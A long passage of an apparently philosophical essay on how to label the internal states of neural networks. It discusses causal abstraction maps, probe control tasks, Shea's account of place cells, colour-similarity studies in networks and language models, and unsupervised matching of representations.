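Roughly, the proof works because each activation identifies its input. The map can therefore compute any variable's value from the activation and store it in a separate coordinate, with the remaining information in the other coordinates. After a swap, the map can convert the altered coordinates back into an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The map itself then carries out the algorithm, much like the interpreter Cummins accused of cheating.

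The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tried training some. They began with a small network for the matching-pairs task, and their most complex map scored over 80% while the network's weights were still random. They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm had one inner variable, for the order in which the names appear. With non-linear maps, it aligned perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size they tried.

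These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. A model with random weights can't, so the successful alignment is evidence of the map's abilities, not of what the model has learned. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only about 3,000 steps into training, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout, including before the first step.

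### Rival explanations of one small network

Simple maps can cause trouble too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network so small that they could list its possible explanations. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Each map simply divided a neuron's activations into those that count as 0 and those that count as 1.

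They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give all the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, so that the activations fit the gates at every step. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network that could hold their variables. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with a combined total of 159 mappings onto the network.

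Méloux and colleagues did not count readings that only swap 0 and 1. Some of the remaining readings assign different gates to the same neuron, so they are different explanations and would give the neuron different labels. Cummins could allow a neuron all of these contents at once, but researchers who call it "the AND neuron" usually mean to exclude the alternatives.

When the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one either.

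It's hard to know how far this carries over to language models, which are far larger and do far more. There is some hope, because when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell, at least up to four gates. A language model has to do many things with the same neurons, which may leave less room for alternative explanations. But nobody has shown that this reduces the number to one, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably put the burden of proof on those who expect the problem to disappear with scale.

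They also ask whether it matters, since two incompatible explanations may serve equally well for predicting or controlling a network. This seems a good answer for someone who wants to steer a model, but not for someone who wants to know what its states represent.

### Control tasks and the case for linearity

Researchers who train probes met a similar problem earlier. A probe with enough capacity can learn the task itself, and its accuracy is then weak evidence about the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this with a control version of part-of-speech tagging. Each word is randomly assigned one of 45 labels and keeps it wherever it appears, so "walk" might always count as a preposition. Nothing in the network's training depended on these labels, so a probe that predicts them must be memorising which label goes with which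 word.

They called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the second could learn almost any labelling of the words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

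In effect, a control task tests how easily the mapping fits one of Newman's arbitrary relations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word in a control task always has the same label, unlike words in real language, so a lookup table is the best possible solution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels drops sharply when the probed model itself has random weights. The score therefore depends partly on the model, not only on the probe. Control tasks are still used, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

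The most common way to limit a mapping is to require it to be linear. A decent causal argument supports this requirement. Units in a network mostly take weighted sums of earlier activations, so whatever a linear probe can read from a layer, the next layer can read in one step. That makes linear relations good candidates for the ones that affect what the network does. The experiments on Pythia also support this requirement, since linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model had learned the task.

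The argument doesn't show that a network can use only linear relations. Later layers can unpack information that an earlier layer stores in a more complicated form, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The Pythia results incline them towards linearity, but they admit they can't formally justify this. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn some of the task by itself. They advise deciding case by case, and insisting on linear maps only where there is reason to think that the network stores the information linearly.

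Requiring a probe to be linear also restricts it little when there are few cases to fit. Suppose a layer has two units, and three inputs produce the activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A linear probe with a constant term returns ax + by + c, which is c for the first input, a + c for the second and b + c for the third. With a = 0.8, b = 0.4 and c = 0.1, the values are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5. Other choices of a, b and c give any other three values, so Newman's result holds here for linear maps too. In general, a linear probe on n units can give arbitrary values to n + 1 activations, unless they happen to be specially arranged, such as with three on one line. If the layer has at least 170 units, a probe fitted to the 171 emotion vectors could therefore rank them by fear, by danger or alphabetically.

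Testing such a probe on a case it wasn't fitted to exposes it, just as a sixth waggle exposes Shea's shuffled list. But the new cases have to differ enough from the ones used for fitting. The non-linear maps for Pythia did well on new sentences with familiar names, but when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low.

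## Place cells in the rat, and the requirement that structure be used

Requiring a mapping to be linear is one way to rule out arbitrary relations. Another is to require that the system itself use the relations among its states. Philosophers who take this approach usually start with the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps the animal find its way. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky discovered place cells there, neurons that each fire mainly when the rat is in one particular area.

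### How a rat might plan a route

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, shows recordings from 32 place cells in a rat moving freely around a square arena. One cell fires when the rat is in the top right corner, another when it is halfway down the left-hand side, and so on. Together they indicate the rat's position accurately, but this alone doesn't amount to a map. The rat could learn to pull a lever in the top right corner by using only the cell for that corner, and no relation between cells. The cells aren't laid out like a map either. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, points out that neighbouring cells are no more likely to correspond to nearby places than two cells chosen at random.

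The map-like relation between place cells is co-activation. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, perhaps because they fire in quick succession as the rat explores, which strengthens the connections between them. These connections matter most when the rat is resting or asleep and the cells run "offline", no longer driven by its current location. The cells then fire in sequences that correspond to routes. Some sequences repeat a route the rat has taken before (replay), and others match a route it is about to take (preplay). Preplayed routes tend to lead to places where the rat has found or seen food.

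Shea thinks the evidence suggests that rats use preplay to plan. For simplicity, he supposes that a rat preplays several sequences that end at the food, then follows the shortest. Most published models search the routes in parallel instead. In several, a signal starts at the cell for the food's location and spreads outwards through connected cells. In another, activity spreads from the cell for the rat's current position. In yet another, the connections themselves steer the sequence along the shortest route. These models show how a rat could use co-activation to plan, but not that rats do so.

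Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two cells fire one millisecond apart for each centimetre between their places. One route to the food passes through a place A, with stretches of 20 and 30 centimetres. Another passes through B and C, with three stretches of 20 centimetres. The firing sequences for the two routes take 50 and 60 milliseconds, so a rat relying on these durations would take the route through A, which is 10 centimetres shorter.

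### Sensitivity and significance

Shea calls a structural correspondence "exploitable" if it meets two requirements:

1. The system's processing is systematically sensitive to the relation among the vehicles.
2. The corresponding relation in the world, and the things it relates, are significant for the system's tasks.

A task here is an outcome that the system achieves reliably from different starting points, and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has reinforced. Reaching the food is a task for the rat because it can get there from many places by many routes, and eating the food strengthened its tendency to go back.

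The first requirement rules out many relations inside the brain. Suppose place cells varied in colour, from pale to dark, in the same order as the places they respond to across the arena. Even a perfect match wouldn't count, because nothing in the hippocampus responds to a cell's colour. The primary visual cortex may be a real example. Neighbouring cells there respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, so the layout looks like a map. But the layout may exist because short connections use less energy. If so, moving the cells while keeping their connections would leave vision as good as before, and the layout would not be exploitable.

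Sensitivity also requires more than reacting differently to different states, since a lookup table does that with a separate instruction for each symbol. If two symbols counted as related whenever they triggered related reactions, Newman's problem would return, because we could get any relation we liked by rewriting the table. Shea therefore requires the relation among the vehicles to exist independently of how later processing reacts to them, and to have the same kind of effect wherever it holds. In the rat, a delay of 20 milliseconds should count for the same amount between any two cells.

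The second requirement rules out arbitrary relations in the world. Newman's construction supplies a relation among teaspoons that matches the rat's co-activations exactly, but that relation has no bearing on whether the rat eats. Shea makes a similar point about the Survey of India, the British colonial mapping project. Under some correspondence, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already matched India's towns and rivers. The surveyors produced a match that people could read and had a use for, as with the map of Oxford.

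Some apparently good cases fail, such as the honeybee's dance. A watching bee follows a single dance and doesn't compare it with others, so Shea concludes that the dance relies on the correlation between each dance and a direction, not on relations among dances. Cummins's toy car is a better case, because it depends on distances along the card corresponding to distances along the floor. If the car constantly detected its own position and moved the pin to suit, it would no longer depend on those distances. Shea adds that for the card to have content, getting through the maze has to be one of the car's tasks, for instance because somebody designed the car to do it.

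### Explaining success directly

A correspondence that meets both requirements is usable. Shea holds that it determines content only if it also explains how the system performs its tasks, and does so without going through some other correspondence. He calls this an unmediated explanatory structural correspondence.

He illustrates the "unmediated" part with light. Even if the delays between place cells matched differences in brightness across the arena more accurately than they matched distances, brightness would still be the worse candidate. The rat gets to the food by covering ground, so brightness could help explain its success only by correlating with location. Someone who labelled the cells with whatever best fitted the recordings would therefore choose the wrong label. The same reasoning excludes the sets of numbers that Cummins thought nobody could rule out, because a match with numbers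 doesn't help explain how the rat gets to the food.

Shea's rough test for finding the right correspondence is to ask how much the system's chance of success would change if each candidate became more or less accurate. In the example above, if the delay between the cells for A and the food rose from 30 milliseconds to 45, the sequence through A would take 65 milliseconds, and the rat would wrongly choose the longer route. A rise to 35 milliseconds would make no difference, because the sequence would take 55 milliseconds, still less than the other route's 60. A single choice between two routes can therefore miss small errors, and it would take many starting points and goals to reveal them.

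Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski had made a closely related proposal in 2017. They argued that structural similarity is a cause of a system's success when changing the degree of similarity would change how well the system does. An experimenter can then check by intervention, at least in principle, whether the structure is used. Shea treats this test only as evidence and warns that it may be inconclusive. For him, the main question is which relations in the world explain why the behaviour was reinforced.

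Shea tries the test on an experiment in which people learned to change one cartoon bird into another. The birds varied in leg and neck length, and distances between patterns of brain activity matched the combined differences in the two lengths. Shea reasons that a more accurate match with both lengths would help people most, a more accurate match with leg length alone would help less, and one with the overall size of the picture would hardly help at all. This seems a sensible way to choose between "leg length" and "leg and neck length" as labels. But the experimenters recorded brain activity without altering it, so they didn't test this ranking.

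### Ramsey's demand, and the trouble with detectors

In 2007 William Ramsey asked why we should call a state inside a brain or a machine a representation at all, when we could simply describe it as a cause. He required that any state we call a representation do a job recognisable as representing. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, compare this to calling the heart a pump, which is fair because the heart moves fluid as ordinary pumps do. By the same standard, a state that guides a system as a map guides a mountaineer can fairly be called a representation. Ramsey thought that classical theories, which explain thinking as computation over symbols, contain such model-like states, but that connectionist theories, which explain it with neural networks, do not. Others have disputed this.

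Lee and Calder follow Gładziejewski in listing four conditions for a structural representation. It must correspond in structure to something relevant to the task and guide action through that correspondence, and the system must be able to use it offline and detect when it is wrong. Place cells are their example of all four. The rat navigates by the map these cells form, plans with it before setting off, and updates it when it doesn't match the arena. Lee and Calder claim that meeting these conditions is sufficient for being a representation, but not that it is necessary.

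Ramsey wanted his demand to exclude mere detectors, which switch on in response to a stimulus and trigger some effect. His critics replied that detectors also share structure with what they detect. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, argued that detectors are structural representations. Nirshberg and Shapiro (2021) argued that the two differ only in degree, and that the problems structural theorists find in detector theories apply equally to structural theories. Marco Facchin concluded that structural representations fail to meet Ramsey's demand. If detectors don't meet it, and they have everything that makes a representation structural, then being structural can't be enough to meet it.

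Artiga illustrates the argument with a cell in a cricket's ear that is on when there is ultrasound, which may come from a hunting bat, and off otherwise. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when on, and ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of background noise. The relation "50 times faster" between the cell's two states then corresponds to the relation "20,000 times the frequency" between the two sounds. The cricket escapes because its cell is in the right state at the right time, so in a loose sense it uses a structural correspondence.

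The cricket doesn't use the relation between the cell's two states, however. Artiga imagines injecting the cricket with a substance that makes the cell fire 100 times faster when on, but leaves it just as good at distinguishing ultrasound from silence. The cricket would escape as often as before. He makes the same argument for a light-sensitive cell with many levels of activity. A list of the light intensity and effect that go with each level would explain why the cell is useful without mentioning any relation between levels.

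This is a good reply to the claim that detectors and structural representations differ only in degree. Some structures are richer than others, and a light-sensitive cell has a richer one than an on-off cell. But either something in the system responds to the relation between two states or nothing does. There may be borderline cases of systematic sensitivity, but the cricket isn't one of them.

The reply has drawbacks, because Artiga finds that "using structure" can mean at least five things. Each definition below adds a condition to the one before it.

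| What the definition adds | Artiga's example |
|---|---|
| The correspondence explains how the system succeeds by using its individual states | The cricket's ultrasound cell |
| The system also relies on relations among the states | A bee's learned link between yellow and nectar |
| Some component responds to those relations | Neurons that fire in time with each other when their features, such as round and yellow, belong to one object |
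| The system performs various mathematical operations on the states | An animal that finds food by comparing its current view with a remembered one |
| The system works offline | Place cells |

The bee example shows why the second definition is still weak. Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink. Local bees learn to link pink with nectar, and do badly once the paint has gone. Bees near a field of sunflowers learn to link yellow with nectar and keep doing well, because their link matches a lasting connection in the world. The bees' success therefore varies with the accuracy of the correspondence, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski require, even though the mechanism may be nothing more than two detectors joined together.

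Stricter definitions exclude the bee, but Artiga doubts that shared structure then explains why place cells seem to be representations. They may seem so because they can run offline, since thinking about what is absent is a hallmark of representation. He also sees no sign that the extra conditions naturally go together. Body clocks, for example, can keep time for days without outside input, though they are arguably just detectors of the time of day.

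These are fair challenges to the idea that shared structure makes something a representation, but they matter less for labels. A researcher who has already decided that place cells represent something, perhaps because they run offline, still has to say what they represent, and the match between delays and distances can help. Artiga sets this question aside.

Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, reports that Facchin has since disavowed his earlier claims because they conflated different kinds of structural representation. Facchin now distinguishes at least four. Maley argues for a single kind, familiar from thermometers and hourglasses. In an analog thermometer, a higher temperature never gives a lower column of liquid. A device that showed 0, 1 and 2 degrees with columns of 12, 44 and 5 centimetres could preserve some invented ordering of heights, but it wouldn't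 be analog, because the actual heights would be in the wrong order. Maley extends this to more dimensions. In a black-and-white photograph, positions on the paper preserve positions in the scene, and shades of grey preserve amounts of light.

Shea, by contrast, counts maps but not thermometers as structural representations. The disagreement is partly about what the term is for. Maley wants to classify representations by how they represent, and says he is not explaining what makes something a representation. He also admits that order-preserving mappings are easy to find. His account therefore gives no basis for choosing between "afraid" and "danger" as labels for the vector in Claude.

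### Which rivals survive

The requirement that structure be used rules out many rival interpretations in the rat's case, though in different ways. Suppose a delay of d milliseconds stood for a distance of d² centimetres. Longer delays would still stand for longer distances, so the order of the delays alone can't rule this out. But the rat adds delays together. On this interpretation, the route through A is 20² + 30² = 1,300 centimetres long and the other is 3 × 20² = 1,200, so the rat takes the route that its map represents as longer, and its success is a fluke.

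A cleverer rival reading is modelled on the powers-of-two reading of the adding machine. A delay of d stands for 2ᵈ, and a route's value is the product of the values of its stretches instead of their sum. The rat then picks the route with the smallest product, which is always the shortest route. The rat's sensitivity to delays doesn't rule this reading out. Shea has to rely on his second requirement, and say that distance explains how the rat reaches food, whereas a quantity that doubles with every centimetre is at best a roundabout description of distance. That seems right, but it's a judgement about explanation, since the structure and the wiring are the same on both readings.

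Changes of scale are harder to rule out. Doubling every distance leaves every comparison between routes the same, so planning alone can't show whether the delays represent distances in centimetres or only relative distances. Shea accepts this, and also leaves open whether the cells pick out locations absolutely, relative to landmarks, or relative to one another. He concludes that the content is indeterminate to that extent. Travel time also seems hard to rule out. If a rat runs at a steady speed over a flat floor, shorter routes take less time, so either the distance or the time could explain why it gets fed. An experimenter could separate the two by spreading deep sand over part of the shortest route.

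If an arena is symmetric, requiring that the rat use the structure doesn't determine which location each place cell represents. A square has eight automorphisms, four rotations (including the identity) and four reflections, and all of them preserve every distance. If the place cells cover a square arena evenly, their co-activations fit the floor in eight ways, and using the structure doesn't distinguish them because mirror-image routes are equally long. Each cell fires when the rat is at a particular place, and this settles which fit is right. Shea says explicitly that this correlation determines which location a cell represents, while the correspondence determines what the relations between cells represent. The labels on the individual cells therefore came from observing where the rat was, as a probe's labels come from its training data.

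Structure can still supply a label once some labels are in place. Shea imagines adding a new cell that never responds to the rat's location but has co-activation links with the others. The cell would represent a place because of those links alone. If the delays give exact distances, a link to one cell whose place is known puts the new cell's place somewhere on a circle, links to two usually leave two possible points, and a link to a third whose place isn't in line with the first two leaves one.

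Applying Shea's second requirement depends on knowing the task. The rat is looking for food, so distances across the floor clearly matter to it. The requirement is harder to apply to a language model that has only predicted text, because the relations that matter to its task may be relations among words.

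## Colour similarities in networks, and matching them without labels

Researchers label a place cell by watching where the rat is when the cell fires. The philosopher Paul Churchland hoped that labelling could rely less on such observations and more on how a network's states are arranged. He identified a state's content with its position in the network's state space, so that states with similar contents lie close together. Colour became a standard test case because people largely agree about which colours are alike and even a small network can learn to sort them.

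### Positions and axes

In Churchland's early examples, each unit in a layer stood for a property, and its activation gave the degree to which the property was present. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, reproduces an example in which colours are points in a space with three axes, each for a different range of wavelengths.

Suppose a network with two units responds to a red card with the activations (0.9, 0.1), and a second network, with three units, responds with (0.2, 0.7, 0.4). We can't tell from these numbers whether the networks represent the card in the same way, because the first number in one list doesn't correspond to the first number in the other. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised this objection in 1992. They argued that we can compare two concepts by position only if they lie in the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their axes have the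 same meanings. Since sameness of meaning was what needed explaining, they called this "the old semantic identity problem back again".

A later paper, *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999), shows how much similarity in a space depends on its axes. Distances in a space of faces might predict which faces look alike if one axis is the width of the nose, but they no longer will if we replace that axis with the weight of the face's owner. People may also have different axes. Suppose one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has an axis that the second person's lacks, so the theory doesn't define how similar their concepts of Nebraska are.

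In 1998, Churchland changed his theory so that a state's content depended on its position relative to the network's other contentful states, and the axes no longer had to mean anything. He paid particular attention to prototypes, the average positions of the states that each category produces. Two networks could then both place red's prototype nearer to purple's than to green's, even if they had different numbers of units.

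### Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks

Churchland's evidence that such comparisons are possible came from Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell. In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998; longer version 2000), they trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network had a single hidden layer of three units between the input and the output.

They wanted to imitate species with different sense organs, so they encoded the samples in four ways. The decimal encoding consisted of 12 readings of the light at different wavelengths, scaled between 0 and 1. The binary encoding represented the same readings as 96 ones and zeros, and a third encoding spread each reading over several units. The fourth gave the network only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627. They trained five networks on each encoding, starting from different random weights.

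They then recorded the hidden layer's activations for every sample and calculated the distance between each pair of samples, giving 196,251 distances per network. To compare two networks, they calculated the correlation between their lists of distances, which is 1 if the distances in one network increase exactly linearly with those in the other, and near 0 if they have no linear relation. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly stretching either network's activation space does not change the correlation, and the networks can have different numbers of units.

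| Networks compared | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, different starting weights | Above 0.87 |
| Decimal, binary and spread-out encodings | Above 0.8 |
| List numbers and any other encoding | Somewhat lower |
| Same encoding, 3 to 10 hidden units (second experiment) | 0.93 on average |
| Decimal readings and list numbers (second experiment) | About 0.3 |

The decimal and spread-out encodings had a correlation of nearly 1 before training, so it isn't surprising that they led to similar hidden layers. The binary encoding is better evidence, since its correlation with the other two was only about 0.6. In the second experiment, the correlation between a network's hidden distances and its input distances averaged 0.23 for the decimal encoding, so the hidden layers weren't merely copies of their inputs.

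The 0.3 in the last row is a poor result for the claim that networks with different senses converge. Laakso and Cottrell attribute it to shorter training in the second experiment. They may be right, but they did not test this.

The networks that received only list numbers could learn to sort the samples by colour without any information about light, because the list happened to be in colour order, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on. Someone who compared such a network's hidden layer with those of the other networks might call one of its clusters "red", but "among the first 115 on the list" describes what the cluster responds to at least as well.

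### Which point is red?

Laakso and Cottrell assume that we can already label each point with the stimulus that produced it. Their method compares the point for sample 40 in one network with the point for sample 40 in another. We can use it to check whether two labelled arrangements agree, but not to identify an unlabelled point as the one for red. In these networks, the word "red" came from the people who sorted the samples and assigned an output unit to each colour.

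Fodor and Lepore objected that this was the wrong kind of comparison, because the axes of a neural space are neurons, whereas the axes of a semantic space are properties such as nose width. Even with a perfect way to find corresponding regions in two neural spaces, we would still need to show that those regions have the same content. This seems right, although Churchland's revised theory no longer needs the axes to mean anything. Laakso and Cottrell showed that one can compare the arrangements, but they relied on Churchland's theory for the claim that matching arrangements have matching contents.

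Churchland also appealed to causal relations between a network's states and things in the world. Those relations would settle which point is red, but Fodor and Lepore asked why, if causes can determine the content of redness, they can't also determine the content of "dog" without positions in a space. One answer is that causes might fix the content of a few states, and the arrangement of states could then determine the rest. Shea's extra place cell, for example, gets its content from its links to cells whose places are known.

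They also doubted that similar content can adequately replace the same content. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "dead" is false of someone in that state. Concept labels have the same problem. "Afraid" and "in danger" are similar, so a theory that determines content only up to similarity may not be able to choose between them.

Two networks' distances can also be highly correlated even if the networks arrange the colours differently. Suppose one network puts the samples of each colour in a tight cluster, with the five clusters at the corners of a regular pentagon in the order red, yellow, green, blue, purple. A second network does the same, but in the order red, green, purple, yellow, blue, so no two colours are neighbours in both networks. With equal numbers of samples for each colour, the correlation between their distances is still about 0.56, because both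 networks put samples of the same colour together. Laakso and Cottrell's best scores are well above this, but the score alone doesn't show how much of the agreement is about which colours are alike.

Neuroscientists now use a similar approach, called representational similarity analysis, to compare brains with one another and with networks. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that the method has produced contradictory findings, possibly because researchers draw incorrect inferences about mechanisms from it.

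Townsend extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to compare the relations between categories explicitly, and applied it to many new networks. The networks that sorted faces could be accurate even when they differed in which faces they represented as similar. This makes sense for tasks like that of an earlier face network Churchland discussed, whose outputs included an arbitrary binary number for each person. That network could name everybody correctly without giving similar faces similar states. The colour networks, however, developed consistent arrangements that matched human judgements of colour.

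Townsend takes the colour results to support the theory of Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, who supervised the thesis. On their theory, a network's activation patterns represent a domain because the similarities and differences among the patterns resemble those among the relevant things in the domain. O'Brien and Opie also tried to find such a resemblance in a network's connection weights, but Townsend concludes that this approach is hard to apply to networks in general.

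The face and colour results suggest that a network's arrangement reflects similarities in the world only when its inputs or its task lead it to. Even when it does, we still have to say what ties the arrangement to particular things in the world. Townsend also discusses Shea's earlier proposal (2007) that contents belong to clusters, and that each cluster represents the category it is most strongly associated with. This proposal gives the label "red" to the correct cluster, but it relies on the cluster's association with red samples, not on its position.

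### Colour words in language models

Laakso and Cottrell's networks learned from examples that people had sorted by colour. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues looked for a similar arrangement in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models that had learned only from text. They gave the models prompts containing colour words, such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive", and recorded the activations. They then compared the activations with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate system designed so that distances roughly follow how different two colours look.

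Williams reports that the researchers used two methods and found modest but statistically significant correspondences. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. His worry about text-trained models applies here, because the match may be a by-product of how people use words such as "turquoise" and "navy".

A year later, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, could map its words onto a space described in the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe two versions of the test. In one, the prompt contained grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled with the direction of the 1, and GPT-3 had to supply the label for a new grid. It handled grids of new sizes and could answer questions about south and west after seeing only northerly or easterly examples.

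In the other version, the examples paired colour names with their RGB values, three numbers from 0 to 255 for the amounts of red, green and blue light. After seeing examples of reds, GPT-3 could predict the values for blues. But many web pages list colour names with their RGB values, so it might have remembered the answers. Patel and Pavlick therefore also used spaces in which the usual answers were wrong. They rotated the whole colour space by 90 degrees in some and reassigned the values at random in others.

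One such rotation turns the values (r, g, b) into (255 − g, r, b). "Red" moves from (255, 0, 0) to (255, 255, 0), normally yellow, and "yellow" moves to (0, 255, 0), normally green. Every name that moves has the wrong values by ordinary standards, but the distances between the colours stay the same. The random version changes the distances too. A model that relies on memorised values should fail in both spaces. The relations among colour words could help a model in the rotated space, but not in the random one.

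GPT-3 did well when Patel and Pavlick rotated the grids, which is good evidence that it was using a pattern among the direction words. But that pattern fits the rotated space as well as the ordinary one, so it can't determine which space the words are about, and the examples in the prompt determined this instead.

The number of automorphisms shows how much the examples have to contribute. The four compass points have eight automorphisms, like the rat's square arena. An example of north reduces these to two, because east and west can still be swapped. Adding an example of east leaves only the identity, so northerly and easterly examples are enough to work out the other two directions. RGB space is a cube, which has 48 automorphisms if the stated relations are distances. The values for pure red reduce these to six, adding pure blue leaves two, and adding pure green leaves one.

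These models are several generations old, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They were early evidence that a model could learn much of the pattern of colours or directions from text. The rotated spaces showed why learning this pattern is different from learning which colour each word names.

### Pairing items by their distances alone

Actual colour similarities are less symmetrical than a cube. Red relates to its neighbours slightly differently from how green relates to its own, and these irregularities might be enough to identify each colour. Unsupervised matching tests this by taking two tables of distances, with no information about which items correspond, and searching for the pairing that makes the distances agree best.

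One way to score a pairing is to take the difference between each distance in the first table and the matching distance in the second, square it, and add up the results. If a(i, j) is the distance between items i and j in the first table, b is the distance in the second, and π(i) is the item paired with i, the mismatch is

the sum, over all pairs i and j, of (a(i, j) − b(π(i), π(j)))².

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people's judgements place four colours along a line, with red at 0, orange at 1, yellow at 2 and green at 4. A network has four states, K, L, M and N, and we know only the distances between them. K is 0.9 from L, 2.2 from M and 2.0 from N. L is 3.1 from M and 1.1 from N, and M is 4.2 from N.

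There are 24 ways to pair the states with the colours. M and N are the furthest apart, so they should be red and green in some order. N's nearest neighbour is 1.1 away, and M's is 2.2 away. Red has a close neighbour and green doesn't, so N should be red and M green. L is then orange and K is yellow. The mismatches for this pairing and the next three best are as follows.

| Red | Orange | Yellow | Green | Total mismatch |
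|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | L | K | M | 0.11 |
| N | K | L | M | 3.71 |
| L | N | K | M | 4.51 |
| M | K | L | N | 4.51 |

The best match is clear only because the gap between yellow and green is much wider than the others. If green were at 3 instead of 4, and the network's states were also evenly spaced, the order red, orange, yellow, green would fit equally well in reverse. If the gap were only slightly wider than the others, small measurement errors could favour the wrong order.

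Here, distances alone were enough to match four unlabelled states to the right colour names, which Laakso and Cottrell's method could not do. Using actual distances on both sides also rules out Newman's trick of inventing a relation to fit. But, as with the hills, somebody had to pick the domain, and the colours in the table were already named.

Trying every pairing soon becomes impossible as the number of items grows. For 93 colours, the number of possible pairings has 145 digits. Researchers instead use methods such as Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which starts with a loose pairing and gradually improves it. In a loose pairing, one item can be partly matched with several others. The method can get stuck on a poor match, so researchers usually run it from many starting points.

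Genji Kawakita and colleagues applied this method to judgements of how similar 93 colours are. They could match the judgements of different groups of people with typical colour vision, colour by colour, without using the colours' names. They could not match the judgements of colour-blind people with those of people with typical vision in this way. In a related study comparing people with language models, they found that GPT-4's judgements matched those of people with typical vision very well, and GPT-3.5's less well.

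A match found without labels is much stronger evidence than a correlation between labelled lists. The researchers used the colours' true identities only to check the answer. If swapping reds and greens, for example, left the typical pattern of similarities almost unchanged, the method would often return the swapped version. However, GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text about colours, so the match shows that it can reproduce the human pattern but not how it acquired it.

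Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) attempted something similar with text embeddings, the vectors that models produce to summarise passages of text. Two models usually give the same passage quite different vectors. Jha and colleagues trained a translator between them without using any passages that both models had encoded. They trained it to produce vectors that looked as if they came from the second model and that could be translated back to recover the originals. The translations were close to the second model's actual vectors for the same passages. Jha and colleagues could also use them to recover information about the original text, so stored vectors can expose that information even to someone without the model that made them.

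Structure can supply labels when the pattern is rich enough, a second system's states already have labels, and there is good reason to think that both systems deal with the same domain. Jha and colleagues could assume a shared domain because both models encode text, but somebody who finds an unfamiliar structure inside a network may have no reason to assume one. Matching also copies any mistakes in the reference system's labels. If its "afraid" vector actually represents danger, the vector matched with it also represents danger and gets the same wrong label.

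### Do large models converge?

Matching would be easier if all capable models arranged their states in the same way. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that they increasingly do. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models converge because they are all approximating the same underlying reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, examine the evidence for this convergence and what it would show about content.

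The evidence comes from measuring kernel alignment. A kernel here is a function that gives the similarity between a model's states for any two inputs. Two models are aligned to the extent that their kernels give similar values for the same pairs of inputs. If one model takes pictures and the other takes text, researchers can treat each picture and its caption as the same input. Huh and colleagues found that alignment rises as models become larger and better at standard tests, even between models with different designs or different kinds of input.

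Like Laakso and Cottrell's correlation, this measure uses known pairs. It shows whether the model's state for a picture of a dog has the same place among its other states as the text model's state for the caption has among its own. It doesn't reveal that either state is about a dog.

Gröger and colleagues (2026) then argued that the rise in alignment is partly a statistical effect. According to Landau and Keren's summary of the result, there are more opportunities for accidental matches between larger models. If researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best score, they choose from 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

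A large number of units can also make unrelated models look aligned. In a space with very many dimensions, random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. If two unrelated models assign random directions to their inputs, each will give a similarity of 1 between an input and itself and about 0 between different inputs. The two tables of similarities are then almost identical, and some scores would count this as close alignment. One can detect the problem by shuffling the pairs, so that a picture of a dog goes with a caption about a bus, and checking whether the score stays high.

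When Gröger and colleagues corrected for the effects of size, many of the reported alignments disappeared, and those that remained were more local. They proposed replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, on which models agree about local relations without converging on a single overall structure. This would also limit unsupervised matching. In the four-colour example, the order of neighbours is the same chain in both directions, and only the size of a gap showed which end was red.

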